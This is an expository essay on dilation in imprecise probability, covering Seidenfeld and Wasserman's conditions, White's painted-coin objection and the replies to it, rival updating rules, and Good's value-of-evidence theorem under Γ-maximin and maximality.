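# Dilation of Imprecise Credences and the Cluelessness Debate

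## How learning a coin toss can widen a set of probabilities

In the theory of imprecise probability, a set of probability functions, instead of a single function, represents what a person believes. Dilation occurs when every possible result of an inquiry would widen the person's range of probabilities for some proposition. Seidenfeld and Wasserman's *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993) was the first systematic study of it. Dilation matters to the debate about cluelessness, the predicament of someone who cannot tell which act has the better long-run consequences, because the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen use sets of probabilities to model that predicament. If evidence can widen such a set, further inquiry may not resolve it.

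### Credences and sets of credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person's credences form a probability function, which means that certainties get 1 and the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of the credences in each. A probability function also gives each act an expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $5.

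For many propositions, the evidence doesn't seem to support a single precise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example that the world will have warmed by over four degrees, on average, by 2080. It is hard to see what could favour a credence of 0.75 over one of 0.75001. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* describes a related difficulty with two coins, one that a person knows is fair and one whose bias the person knows nothing about. The standard Bayesian appeals to symmetry and assigns a credence of 0.5 to heads for both coins, even though the person has good evidence for that number only in the case of the fair coin.

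An imprecise credence is a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a representor. Roughly, the set contains every probability function compatible with the person's evidence. The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest value that the functions in the set assign to it (strictly, the greatest lower bound), and the upper probability is the highest. Both are 0.5 for the fair coin, while for the wholly unknown coin they are 0 and 1. Expected values also form a range. If the probability of heads runs from 0.3 to 0.8, the $10 bet has an expected value anywhere from $3 to $8.

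The only updating rule dilation needs is conditioning, applied to each function in the representor. A Bayesian with a single function P who learns B replaces the old probability of A with the conditional probability P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). A person with a representor discards any function that gave B a probability of 0 and updates the rest in the same way. The updated functions make up the new representor.

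### The two-coin case

Suppose that coin X is fair and coin Y is independent of it. The evidence shows only that Y's chance of heads, p, is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the representor contains one probability function for each value of p in [0.3, 0.8]. The coins match if both land heads, which has probability 0.5p, or if both land tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − p). These sum to 0.5 whatever p is, so before the toss the credence in a match is precisely 0.5.

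If X lands heads, the coins match only if Y also lands heads, which has probability p, so the range for a match becomes [0.3, 0.8]. If X lands tails, a match requires Y to land tails, which has probability 1 − p, so the range becomes [0.2, 0.7]. 0.5 lies strictly inside both ranges. The person can therefore foresee, before the toss, that their sharp credence in a match will become a wide one whichever way X lands.

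Each function behaves normally on its own. On the function with p = 0.3, the probability of a match falls to 0.3 if X lands heads and rises to 0.7 if X lands tails, which average to the original 0.5. On the function with p = 0.8, it rises to 0.8 after heads and falls to 0.2 after tails. The two probabilities move in opposite directions on either result, so the set spreads out around 0.5.

Learning can make a probability less precise without dilating it. If p lies in [0.6, 0.8] instead, the probability of a match is still 0.5 before the toss of X. Afterward it is a range, [0.6, 0.8] if X lands heads and [0.2, 0.4] if X lands tails. Neither range contains 0.5, so this is not dilation. Every function in the representor makes a match more likely than not after heads and less likely than not after tails, so a person who sees the toss learns which is the case. They don't learn this when p lies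 in [0.3, 0.8], because both ranges then include 0.5.

In a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that conditioning in such cases reveals existing uncertainty rather than adding any. The numbers here support this view. Before the toss, the probability that the coins match *and* X lands heads is 0.5p, which runs from 0.15 to 0.40, so the representor was already imprecise about that combination. The imprecision cancelled out in the overall probability of a match, and learning how X landed undoes the cancellation.

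The case also works in the other direction. Suppose a friend looks at both coins and reports only whether they match. The probability that the fair coin X landed heads goes from 0.5 to p if the coins match and to 1 − p if they don't, so the report dilates the credence in heads even though everyone knows X is fair. Eva and Stern discuss a version in which nothing is known about the second coin, and the credence spreads over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

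Others noticed such cases before Seidenfeld and Wasserman. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published an argument that free evidence is always worth having before a decision. The philosopher Isaac Levi and Seidenfeld responded by pointing out dilation to Good. According to Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*, Good's 1974 reply is the first published record of it. The standard textbook example comes from Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Someone tosses a coin twice, each toss has a probability of exactly 0.5 of landing heads, and the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability of two heads can be anything from 0, if the second toss always comes out opposite to the first, to 0.5, if it always matches. The probability of heads on the first toss, given heads on the second, is this number divided by 0.5, the probability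 of heads on the second toss, so it can be anything from 0 to 1.

### When dilation occurs

An inquiry corresponds to a partition, a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. In the two-coin case the partition is {X lands heads, X lands tails}. Write L(A) and U(A) for the lower and upper probabilities of a proposition A, and L(A | B) and U(A | B) for its lower and upper probabilities after conditioning on B. The partition dilates A if, for every B in it,

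L(A | B) < L(A) ≤ U(A) < U(A | B).

Seidenfeld and Wasserman call this *strict* dilation. They use "dilation" alone more broadly, to include cases in which one end of the range stays the same. If p lay in [0.5, 0.8], the toss of X would produce such a case, because 0.5 would be an endpoint of both resulting ranges. Below, "dilation" means strict dilation.

Their conditions concern dependence between A and B. For a single function P, let

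S(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

P(A | B) equals S times P(A), so S is 1 when A and B are independent on P, above 1 when B makes A more probable, and below 1 when B makes A less probable. Seidenfeld and Wasserman assume that the set of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary when distance is measured by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two functions assign to any one event. They also assume that every B in the partition has a lower probability above 0. Under these assumptions, each lower and upper probability is attained by some function in the set.

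Seidenfeld and Wasserman prove two necessary conditions for the partition to dilate A. First, for every B, any function that attains L(A | B) has S below 1, and any function that attains U(A | B) has S above 1. A function that attains L(A | B) gives A a conditional probability below L(A), and its unconditional probability for A cannot be lower than L(A), so on that function B lowers the probability of A. The proof for U(A | B) is parallel. Second, for every B, the set contains at least one function on which A and B are independent. This follows from the first condition because the set is convex. It contains every mixture of a function with S below 1 and a function with S above 1, and S must pass through 1 as the mixture shifts from one to the other. They call the functions with S equal to 1 the surface of independence, and dilation requires that this surface cut through the set.

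A third theorem gives a sufficient condition. The partition dilates A if, for every B, some function that attains L(A) has S below 1 and some function that attains U(A) has S above 1. Conditioning on B then lowers the first function's probability for A below L(A) and raises the second's above U(A). The theorem about the surface of independence needs convexity but not closure, and the other two hold without convexity.

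The two-coin representor meets the assumptions because the functions for p in [0.3, 0.8] form a line segment that includes both endpoints. For a match and heads on X, S is 2p, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.6. For a match and tails on X, S is 2(1 − p), which ranges from 0.4 to 1.4. Every function gives a match probability 0.5, so every function attains both the lower and the upper bound, and the sufficient condition holds for both results of the toss. The surface of independence is the single function with p = 0.5, on which Y is also fair and the toss of X is irrelevant to whether the coins match. If p is instead limited to [0.6, 0.8], that function is excluded. S for heads then ranges from 1.2 to 1.6 and never reaches 1, so the necessary condition fails and dilation is impossible.

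X and Y are independent on every function in the set, but the proposition that dilates is the match, which is independent of X only if p is exactly 0.5. Pedersen and Wheeler stress that if A is independent of every B in the partition, on every function in the set, then learning B cannot dilate A.

There is a gap between the necessary and the sufficient conditions for dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler (2014) claimed to have closed it with a single condition on the functions near the conditional bounds. Nielsen and Stewart refuted the claim in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (2021), using a set made up of two functions and their mixtures. In their example, the probability of A initially runs from 0.25 to 0.625. After one result, E2, it runs from 0.056 to 0.923, which is wider at both ends. After the other, E1, it runs from 0.273 to 0.833. The lower end has risen, so this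 is not dilation, even though the surface of independence cuts through the set and both necessary conditions hold. The function that gives A its lowest probability after E1 initially gave A 0.625. Its S of 0.436 reduces that to 0.273, which is still above the 0.25 that the other function initially gave A.

For inquiries with two possible results, Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already found a necessary and sufficient condition that makes this comparison. Where a single function attains L(A | B), its S must be smaller than L(A) divided by that function's probability for A, and a matching requirement applies at the upper end. In the counterexample, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4, so an S of 0.436 is too large. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample and repaired their condition by measuring dependence against L(A) and U(A). The repair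 works for partitions of any size, though it comes close to restating the definition. They also noticed that in the same example, learning whether A is true does dilate E1, from a range of 0.25 to 0.458, so dilation can run in only one direction, unlike in the two-coin case.

Dilation can occur even when the sufficient condition fails. Take two functions that both give B a probability of 0.5. On the first, A has probability 0.18 if B is true and 0.8 if B is false; on the second, these probabilities are 0.82 and 0.2. The overall probability of A ranges only from 0.49 to 0.51, but learning whether B is true widens the range to roughly 0.2 to 0.8, whichever result is learned. The only function that attains 0.49 makes A *more* probable if B is false, whereas the sufficient condition requires A to be less probable in that case. Wasserman and Seidenfeld studied this kind of set, which consists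 of two functions with equal and opposite dependence plus their mixtures. They found that dilation occurs when uncertainty about the dependence between A and B is large relative to uncertainty about A itself. In the two-coin case there is no initial uncertainty about the probability of a match, so any doubt about the direction of the dependence is enough.

### How far dilation extends

In *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities*, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1994) studied sets of probabilities that diverge as evidence increases. They contrasted dilation with classic theorems by Leonard Savage and by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which show that, under certain conditions, people who start from different probabilities come to agree as their shared evidence grows. Stewart and Nielsen question this contrast in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. The merging theorems of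 Blackwell and Dubins concern the distance between whole probability functions in the limit, whereas dilation concerns the range of probabilities for one proposition and may need only one toss. In *Divisive Conditioning* (1997), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman extended their analysis to particular families of sets that statisticians use, such as those containing every probability function within a certain distance of a given one.

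Data can also make dilation rarer. Wasserman and Seidenfeld considered a set of prior probabilities that fixes the probability that an unknown quantity falls in each of k equal intervals but leaves open how that probability is distributed within each interval. Learning that the quantity lies in a region that cuts across intervals can dilate such a set badly. Ordinary statistical data, which bear on the quantity only through the likelihood of the observations, dilate it much less, and in their example the region where dilation occurs shrinks in proportion to 1/k as the intervals get finer. For sets built around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, they report that immunity to dilation depends on the set's shape, not its size. Under a mild symmetry requirement, the only immune sets are those that contain every density whose highest value is at most some fixed multiple of its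 lowest.

Fair coins remove most of this immunity. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that if any proposition has an imprecise probability strictly between 0 and 1, then adding two independent events, one with probability 0.5 and the other with a suitably chosen known probability, always produces a proposition that dilates. For example, coin Y, with p in [0.6, 0.8], escaped dilation above. If a third independent coin, Z, has a known 0.7 chance of heads, the probability that Y and Z both land heads runs from 0.42 to 0.56, a range that straddles 0.5. The proposition that X lands heads if and only if Y and Z both do has a probability of exactly 0.5 before anyone looks at X. Afterwards, its probability is [0.42, 0.56] if X landed heads and [0.44, 0.58] if X landed tails.

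Wasserman and Seidenfeld argue that how much dilation matters depends on what the set of probability functions represents. Some statisticians regard a single function as the ideal and use a set because they have not yet identified that function. They can in principle do the extra work, and dilation fades as the set shrinks. If the set instead completely describes what someone believes, as Walley and others hold, there is no more precise belief to identify, and that person has to accept dilation.

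## White's painted coin and the case against imprecise credences

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), Roger White used a case of dilation to argue that imprecise credences cannot be rational. Topey retells the case in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Mark has no idea whether a proposition p is true, but he knows that Jack knows. Jack paints over a fair coin so that Mark can't tell which side is heads. He writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, with the true sentence on the heads side, and tells Mark that he has done so. Then he tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "p" facing up.

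When Mark sees "p", he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, because "p" is on the heads side if p is true and on the tails side if p is false. If he had seen "not p", he would have learned that the coin landed heads if and only if p is false.

This case has the same structure as the two-coin case, with the truth of p in place of the second coin and "p" facing up in place of a match. Take any function in Mark's representor and let x be its probability for p. The probability that "p" faces up is 0.5, and the probability that the coin lands heads and p is true is 0.5x, so the probability of heads given "p" is 0.5x / 0.5 = x. The probability of p given "p" is also x, because when "p" faces up, p is true if and only if the coin landed heads. The same reasoning for "not p" completes the table.

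| Probability of | Before the toss | If "p" faces up | If "not p" faces up |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | x | x | x |
| heads | 0.5 | x | 1 − x |

Mark knows nothing about p, so for every x from 0 to 1, his representor contains a function that assigns p credence x. His credence in p is [0, 1] throughout. His credence in heads starts at exactly 0.5 and spreads to [0, 1] whichever side he sees.

White thinks that Mark's credence in heads should stay at 0.5. Mark knows that the coin is fair, and seeing a sentence he has no view about seems to give him no evidence about how it landed. But once he sees "p", his credence in heads has to equal his credence in p, so at least one of them must change. Sharpening his credence in p to 0.5 also seems unjustified, since the toss gives him no information about whether p is true. White concludes that Mark's credence in p should have been 0.5 from the start, in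 line with the principle of indifference, on which two possibilities get equal credence when nothing favors either.

The visible sentence can be relevant to heads. If Mark had a precise credence of 0.9 in p, seeing "p" would raise his credence in heads to 0.9, and White agrees. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, people should match their credences to known chances unless they have more direct evidence about the outcome. So the dispute is over whether a link between heads and p counts as such evidence for someone who knows nothing about p. James Joyce, the main defender of imprecise credences against White, holds that it does. In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, he calls the link "highly evidentially relevant" to heads even under complete ignorance.

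### The reflection objection

Before the toss, Mark can work out that his credence in heads will be [0, 1] whatever he sees. White asks why he shouldn't adopt that credence immediately. The question relies on Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle (1984), according to which a person's credence in a proposition, supposing their later credence in it will be r, should be r. The principle has exceptions for people who expect to forget things or reason badly, but Mark expects only to learn something and respond rationally. If he follows the principle, though, he must give up his credence of 0.5 in heads before the toss, even though he knows the coin is fair. Eva and Stern describe the problem as a conflict between deferring to known chances and deferring to one's own future credences. Van Fraassen stated Reflection for precise credences, and they note that it can be extended to sets in several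 ways, only some of which produce the conflict.

Joyce accepts that heads dilates, which he calls "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities" (quoted in Topey). He denies that Mark can foresee a single future attitude to heads. The range for heads is [0, 1] after either "p" or "not p", but the two belief states are complementary. Every function gives heads the same probability as p after "p", and the same probability as not p after "not p". For example, a function that gives p a probability of 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after "p" and 0.1 after "not p". More generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, lower and upper probabilities only summarize a representor and omit information about the belief state.

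Topey answers that people apply Reflection all the time without knowing everything about their future beliefs. In his example, Mark can't remember who came to his party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda came, 0.7 that Becky came and 0.7 that Carl came. Tomorrow Jill will tell him either that Amanda and Becky both came or both stayed away, or the same about Amanda and Carl. By Topey's calculation, either report would put Mark's credence that Amanda came at 0.5, so he should move to 0.5 today, even though the reports link Amanda to different people. Both reports could be true, so Mark should also allow for how Jill picks one. If the guests decided independently and Jill picks at random when both are true, his credence would be about 0.43 after either report, so Topey's point still holds.

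In the party case, unlike the coin case, Mark's credence about Amanda comes from a single probability function. A probability function's current value must be an average of the values it might take tomorrow, so if both of those are 0.43, the current value must be 0.43 too. For the coin, the two later values are x and 1 − x, which average 0.5 on every function in the representor, so no function gives Mark a reason to change his credence in heads before the toss. White's objection therefore needs a version of Reflection that applies to the whole range, and the averaging that justifies Reflection for precise credences doesn't support that version.

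Topey has a second argument against Joyce. Suppose Mark's attitude to heads after "p" differs from his attitude to heads after "not p". After "p" it must match his attitude to p, and after "not p" it must match his attitude to not p. The toss changes neither his attitude to p nor his attitude to not p, so these must have differed all along, although he knew nothing about either. Joyce's side can accept this conclusion, because if Mark were equally confident in p and not p, his credence in p would be 0.5, and imprecise credences are meant to distinguish that state from having no view.

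### Many painted coins

White also asks what Mark should expect over a long series of such tosses, each with a new proposition he knows nothing about. About half the coins should land heads, so it seems odd for Mark to lose his opinion about heads every time he looks at one.

Before the tosses, every function in the representor puts the expected share of heads at one half. Afterward, the coins that landed heads are exactly the ones showing a true sentence, so the share of heads equals the share of true sentences among those Mark can see. If he knew that nine in ten of them were true, he would conclude that nine in ten coins had landed heads. A defender of dilation can say that Mark's ignorance about the visible sentences becomes ignorance about the share of heads. White can reply that, for someone who knows nothing about the sentences, the fairness of the coins is still the best available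 evidence. The long series makes the spread more striking, but the disagreement is the same as for one toss.

For the version with two coins, Pedersen and Wheeler discuss a betting test that they credit to Clark Glymour. A player guesses how a fair coin landed after learning that it matched a second coin with an unknown but fixed chance β of heads. A right guess wins €1 and a wrong one loses €1. A player who always guesses heads gains 2β − 1 on average, so an opponent who chooses a low β can bankrupt the player. If the player instead chooses each guess by flipping another fair coin, the average loss is zero for every β. Pedersen and Wheeler conclude that the player can keep a credence of 0.5 and treat the report of a match as irrelevant. But random guessing would also break even for a player who knew that β was 0.9, and for that player the report would obviously be relevant. So the fact that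 randomizing is safe doesn't show that the player's credence should be 0.5.

### Irrelevance and independence

Pedersen and Wheeler's broader complaint is that the most striking examples of dilation depend on confusion about independence. For a single probability function, A and B are independent if and only if learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged. For a set of functions, this one relation splits into three:

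- B is *epistemically irrelevant* to A if the lower and upper probabilities of A stay the same whether one learns B or its negation.
- A and B are *epistemically independent* if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.
- A and B are *completely stochastically independent* if they are independent on every function in the set.

Complete stochastic independence implies epistemic independence, which implies irrelevance, but neither converse holds. Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate this with a coin so thick that it lands on its edge with probability 0.4, and on its black and white sides with probability 0.3 each. An announcer calls out the color, choosing black or white by some unknown method when the coin lands on its edge. Whatever the first call is, the probability that the second call is black still ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the calls are epistemically independent. But the announcer may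 be basing the second call on the first, so some probability functions in the set make the calls dependent.

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that White starts from the idea that a report of a match is irrelevant to how the fair coin landed, and then treats the two as completely stochastically independent. That would rule out every function except the one with x = 0.5, and so eliminate the imprecision. They also fault Joyce for supposing that the theory of imprecise probability *forces* dilation here. They describe a model in which the report is irrelevant to the fair coin, even though learning how the fair coin landed dilates the probability of a match. They offer it mainly to show that the theory can accommodate both intuitions.

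The drawback of this model is that it gets the asymmetry by using a different set of functions for each direction. In White's case, heads and "p" facing up each have probability 0.5 on every function, so the probability of heads given "p" always equals the probability of "p" given heads. With one representor updated by conditioning, either both ranges spread or neither does. Pedersen and Wheeler's criticism of White's inference doesn't depend on this model, but their criticism of Joyce does. Someone who keeps one set, treats p and the toss as independent, and updates by conditioning cannot avoid the spread.

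### Losing opinions without credences

Precise credences never dilate, because the range for each proposition is a single number before and after learning. But sets of probabilities aren't the only model of belief that is vulnerable. Eva and Stern consider only comparative judgments instead of credences, such as being at least as confident in one proposition as in another. They prove that weak and plausible norms for such judgments are enough to create situations where a rational person inevitably loses opinions by learning.

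A version of White's case shows how this can happen. Mark is exactly as confident that a fair coin will land heads as that it will land tails. A second coin has one black side and one gray side. He has no view about which side is more likely to land face up, and he doesn't regard them as equally likely. He then learns that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black. He must now be as confident in heads as in black, and as confident in tails as in gray. If he still can't compare black with gray, he can no longer compare heads with tails. The same would happen if he learned that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the second landed gray.

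This result assumes that a rational person may leave some pairs of propositions unranked. Someone who ranks black and gray equally, as the principle of indifference recommends, keeps their opinion about the fair coin but gives up the distinction between equal confidence and having no view. Eva and Stern present the options as a trilemma and don't choose among them.

### Accuracy and unprompted changes

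Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, consider people who change how precise their credences are without any new evidence. They use "dilating" for moving from a single probability function to a set that contains it, and "contracting" for the reverse. They argue that the many accounts of accuracy that score credences by their distance from the truth allow both moves. On one version, a person with a credence of 0.1 in intelligent alien life could widen it to [0, 1] and then narrow it to 0.9, just because they find believing in aliens more fun.

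One proposal is to judge credences by the guesses they permit when someone has to choose between answers. A guess is permissible unless the person is more confident in another answer. For an imprecise credence, being more confident in another answer means that every function in the representor gives that answer a higher probability. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain who must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads has to guess heads. If they widened the credence to [0.3, 0.7], they could also guess rain, which they currently regard as the worse guess. Dilating only adds guesses of this kind, so a person who wants to guess correctly shouldn't do it. Contracting only removes guesses, and a person with an imprecise credence has no accuracy-based reason to object, because the wider state is never better according to at least one function in the representor, the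 one they would keep.

The argument relies on an account of imprecise credences as gaps in a person's comparative judgments, and it doesn't allow people to abstain from guessing. It also doesn't count against the spread in White's case, since Mark's credence in heads widens only after he learns something. Instead, it helps answer White's question about why Mark shouldn't adopt the spread in advance. If Mark widened his credence in heads before the toss, he could guess heads over an event with a known chance of 0.6, which is the worse guess according to every function in his current representor. Builes and colleagues don't discuss widening a representor that is already imprecise about something else, as Mark's is, but the reasoning carries over to guesses between heads and events with known chances.

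Their permission to contract has odder consequences after the toss. Mark could return to a credence of 0.5 in heads by keeping only the function with x = 0.5, but he would then also have a credence of 0.5 in p. He could equally well keep only the function with x = 0.9.

### Dilation and overall disagreement

The range for one proposition can widen without the functions in the set moving apart overall. Stewart and Nielsen measure the distance between two functions by total variation, the largest gap between them on any one event. They call it "distention" when the greatest distance between functions in the set grows whatever the result. They prove that dilation and distention can each occur without the other.

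One of their examples has the same numbers as White's case with just two functions, for x = 0.1 and x = 0.9. The toss dilates the credence in heads from 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. But the two functions already differed by 0.8 about p, and the largest gap between them after the toss is still 0.8. The distance stays the same for any two values of x in White's case, so the toss extends an existing disagreement about p to heads without increasing the overall disagreement. In another example, with four possible states, the distance between two functions rises from 0.1 to either 1/6 or 3/28, even though no inquiry could dilate any event.

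These verdicts depend on the choice of measure. In the four-state example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare probability functions, falls whichever result comes in. Stewart and Nielsen also point out that precise probabilities can behave strangely when they add up correctly over finite lists of incompatible events but not over infinite ones. An inquiry with infinitely many possible results can then raise the probability of the same event whichever result comes in. Dilation can occur with only two possible results, so it doesn't depend on there being infinitely many.

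### Other updating rules

Another response keeps sets of probabilities but replaces the rule that conditions every function. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability always uses the most precise estimate available, so dilation cannot occur in it, but this policy conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares conditioning with two rules developed for belief functions, a special class of lower probabilities. Dempster's rule sets the new upper probability of A given B to the highest probability of A and B together, divided by the highest probability of B. The Geometric rule sets the new lower probability by the same formula, using the lowest probabilities instead.

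Gong and Meng apply the rules to a puzzle from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A champion boxer will fight a champion wrestler, and nobody knows anything about who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin, and a witness later reports that it landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Conditioning dilates heads to [0, 1], as in White's case. Dempster's rule leaves heads at 0.5, because the highest probability of heads together with a boxer's win is 0.5, and the highest probability that the report is true is 1. The latter is 1 because the model doesn't assume that the coin and the fight are independent. But the rule also narrows the boxer's chance of winning from [0, 1] to exactly 0.5, and the opposite report would do the same. White's question then applies to the boxer. If every possible report would lead to 0.5, why not start there? Dempster's rule also depends on the lack of an independence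 assumption to avoid dilating heads. With independence built in, as for the painted coin, the highest probability of the report is 0.5, and the same formula dilates heads to [0, 1].

The puzzle of the three prisoners is a worse problem for both alternative rules. One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, has been chosen at random for a pardon. A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If δ is the probability that the guard names B when A has the pardon, A's probability of living after this answer is δ / (1 + δ). Nobody knows δ, so conditioning dilates the probability from 1/3 to [0, 1/2], and does the same if the guard names C. Whichever prisoner the guard names, Dempster's rule raises A's probability of living to exactly 1/2, and the Geometric rule lowers it to 0.

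Gong and Meng classify both results as *sure loss*, because someone who bet according to them could be certain to lose money. Before the guard speaks, a follower of Dempster's rule would sell, for $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if A lives. After either answer, they would buy it back for $0.45. Gong and Meng prove that conditioning never leads to sure loss.

They do not consider conditioning faultless. After the guard names B, the probability reaches its upper value of 1/2 only if he always names B when he has a choice. After he names C, it reaches 1/2 only if he always names C when he has a choice. No guard can do both, so the two ranges taken together include combinations of values that no function in the set allows. The same is true of White's coin, where no function makes heads probable both after "p" and after "not p", and Joyce's reply relies on this.

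According to Gong and Meng, how serious dilation is depends on what the ranges mean. If a range is an estimate of a true probability, an inquiry that is certain to widen the range defeats its own purpose. If the ends of the range are instead the prices at which a person would buy or sell a bet, a wider range only means that the person declines more bets, whereas sure loss is intolerable.

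## Paying to avoid free evidence

Dilation can lead people to decline bets that they would have accepted before they learned anything. This harms them if the bets were worth taking, so someone who foresees it may prefer not to learn. Under some decision rules, they would even pay to stay ignorant. That conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of free evidence.

### Good's theorem

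Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a proposition's probability relative to a lot of evidence over its probability relative to a little. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's answer and traces earlier versions of it to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. The theorem says that if a person has to choose one of several acts and can first find out, at no cost, which member of a partition is true, then finding out before choosing never has a lower expected value than choosing immediately. It has a higher expected value unless a single act would be best whatever the person learned.

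Suppose that coin X is fair, coin Y has a known 0.8 chance of landing heads, and a bet costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the coins match. Without seeing either coin, a person gives a match a probability of 0.5, so the bet has an expected profit of $0.10 and they accept it. If they first see X land heads, the expected profit is $0.40. If they see tails, it is −$0.20 and they decline. Looking first therefore gives them an expected profit of half of $0.40 plus half of nothing, or $0.20.

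The general argument is just as short. Let V(A | E) be the expected value of act A after the person learns E. Then

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ V(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × V(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now, when the person has to pick one act for all the possible results. The left-hand side is the value of looking first, which lets them pick the best act for each result. They could still pick the same act whatever the result, so looking can't be worse on average.

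The theorem assumes that the person has a single probability function, maximizes expected value, and is certain that they will update by conditioning. It also assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't change the available acts or the values of their outcomes. If a friend reveals the murderer in a detective novel, the evidence isn't free in Good's sense, because it spoils the book. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will update by conditioning can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information, even if their credences are precise.

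### The bet on matching coins

In the original case, p, Y's chance of heads, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, so the person needs a rule for choosing between ranges of expected value. Under *Γ-maximin*, they choose the act whose lowest expected value across the representor is highest. Under the *maximality rule*, an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value on every function in the representor.

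| | Expected value of the bet | Γ-maximin | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking at X | $0.10 | accept | accept |
| X landed heads | −$0.10 to $0.40 | decline | accept or decline |
| X landed tails | −$0.20 to $0.30 | decline | accept or decline |

A person who follows Γ-maximin and looks at X will decline the bet however X lands, and end up with nothing. If they don't look, they will accept a bet worth $0.10. They would therefore pay any amount below $0.10 to avoid seeing the toss.

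The bet on a match is a hedge between a bet on Y landing heads and a bet on Y landing tails, and looking at X removes the hedge.

A chooser can be willing to pay more than this to avoid evidence. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler consider a similar bet that wins $1 on a match and loses $1 otherwise, where the only alternative is a certain loss of $0.50. The uncertain event has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The bet is worth $0 before the toss, and afterward its value ranges from −$0.80 to $0.80. A Γ-maximin chooser who sees the toss will therefore take the certain loss, and would pay almost $0.50 not to see it.

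### Whether planning ahead helps

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) use an example with the same structure, in which a person bets on the color of a marble and can first learn which of two urns it will come from. They compare the representor to a committee whose members have the same values but different probability functions. Good's theorem applies to each member individually. In the coin case, a member who is sure p is 0.8 values looking at $0.20, and one who is sure p is 0.3 values it at $0.15. For members with p between 0.4 and 0.6, looking is worth $0.10, the same as not looking. Since no member thinks looking is worse, it seems the committee could never have a reason to pay to avoid it.

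Bradley and Steele reply that each member is imagining that they alone will make the later choice. In fact the committee will make it, and if it uses Γ-maximin, it will decline the bet. Every member can predict this, so they all agree that looking is worth nothing and that they should pay a little to avoid it. Bradley and Steele compare this reasoning to that of Odysseus, who would most like to stay untied and on the ship while he hears the sirens. He knows that he would jump overboard if he were untied, so he has himself tied to the mast. Decision theorists call a chooser sophisticated if they take their own later choices into account, and naive if they ignore them.

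One might reply that the person could look at X but commit in advance to accepting the bet. This plan is worth $0.10 on every function, as much as not looking, so the person has no reason to pay to avoid looking. Someone using Γ-maximin to choose among whole plans would also choose this one, since accepting only after heads could be worth as little as −$0.05, accepting only after tails could be worth as little as −$0.10, and always declining is worth nothing.

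Committing to accept the bet amounts to ignoring the toss. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that when a set of probabilities represents a person's uncertainty, it is sometimes reasonable to ignore even relevant information, and they point out that doing so avoids dilation. But a person who merely intends to ignore the toss will still see how X lands. If it lands heads, say, they face a bet that could be worth −$0.10, and Γ-maximin requires them to decline it.

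For this reason, Bradley and Steele count only present acts as options, not plans for later choices. If the person could sign a binding contract to accept, signing would be a present act, and a Γ-maximin chooser would sign. Without such a contract, the reply requires people to stick to a plan that they would now abandon under their own decision rule. Bradley and Steele remark that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. But on their account of planning, a Γ-maximin chooser can't ignore it, which seems a good reason to reject the rule.

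### What maximality permits

A person who follows maximality can't predict their choice after looking, because the rule allows them to accept or decline. Bradley and Steele therefore give looking a set of expected values on each function, one for every permissible combination of later choices. With p at 0.8, looking is worth $0.20 if the person will accept only after heads, $0.10 if they will always accept, nothing if they will always decline, and −$0.10 if they will accept only after tails. One option beats another on a function only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Paying a cent not to look is worth $0.09, which is between the lowest and highest values of looking, so both looking and paying are permissible.

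Maximality never *requires* anyone to avoid free evidence. Take any function in the representor. After each result, the act that is best on that function is permissible, because no other act can beat it on every function. So someone who looks may choose that function's best act after each result. By Good's theorem, looking and then choosing this way is worth at least as much on that function as not looking. Not looking therefore can't beat looking on every function, so maximality permits looking.

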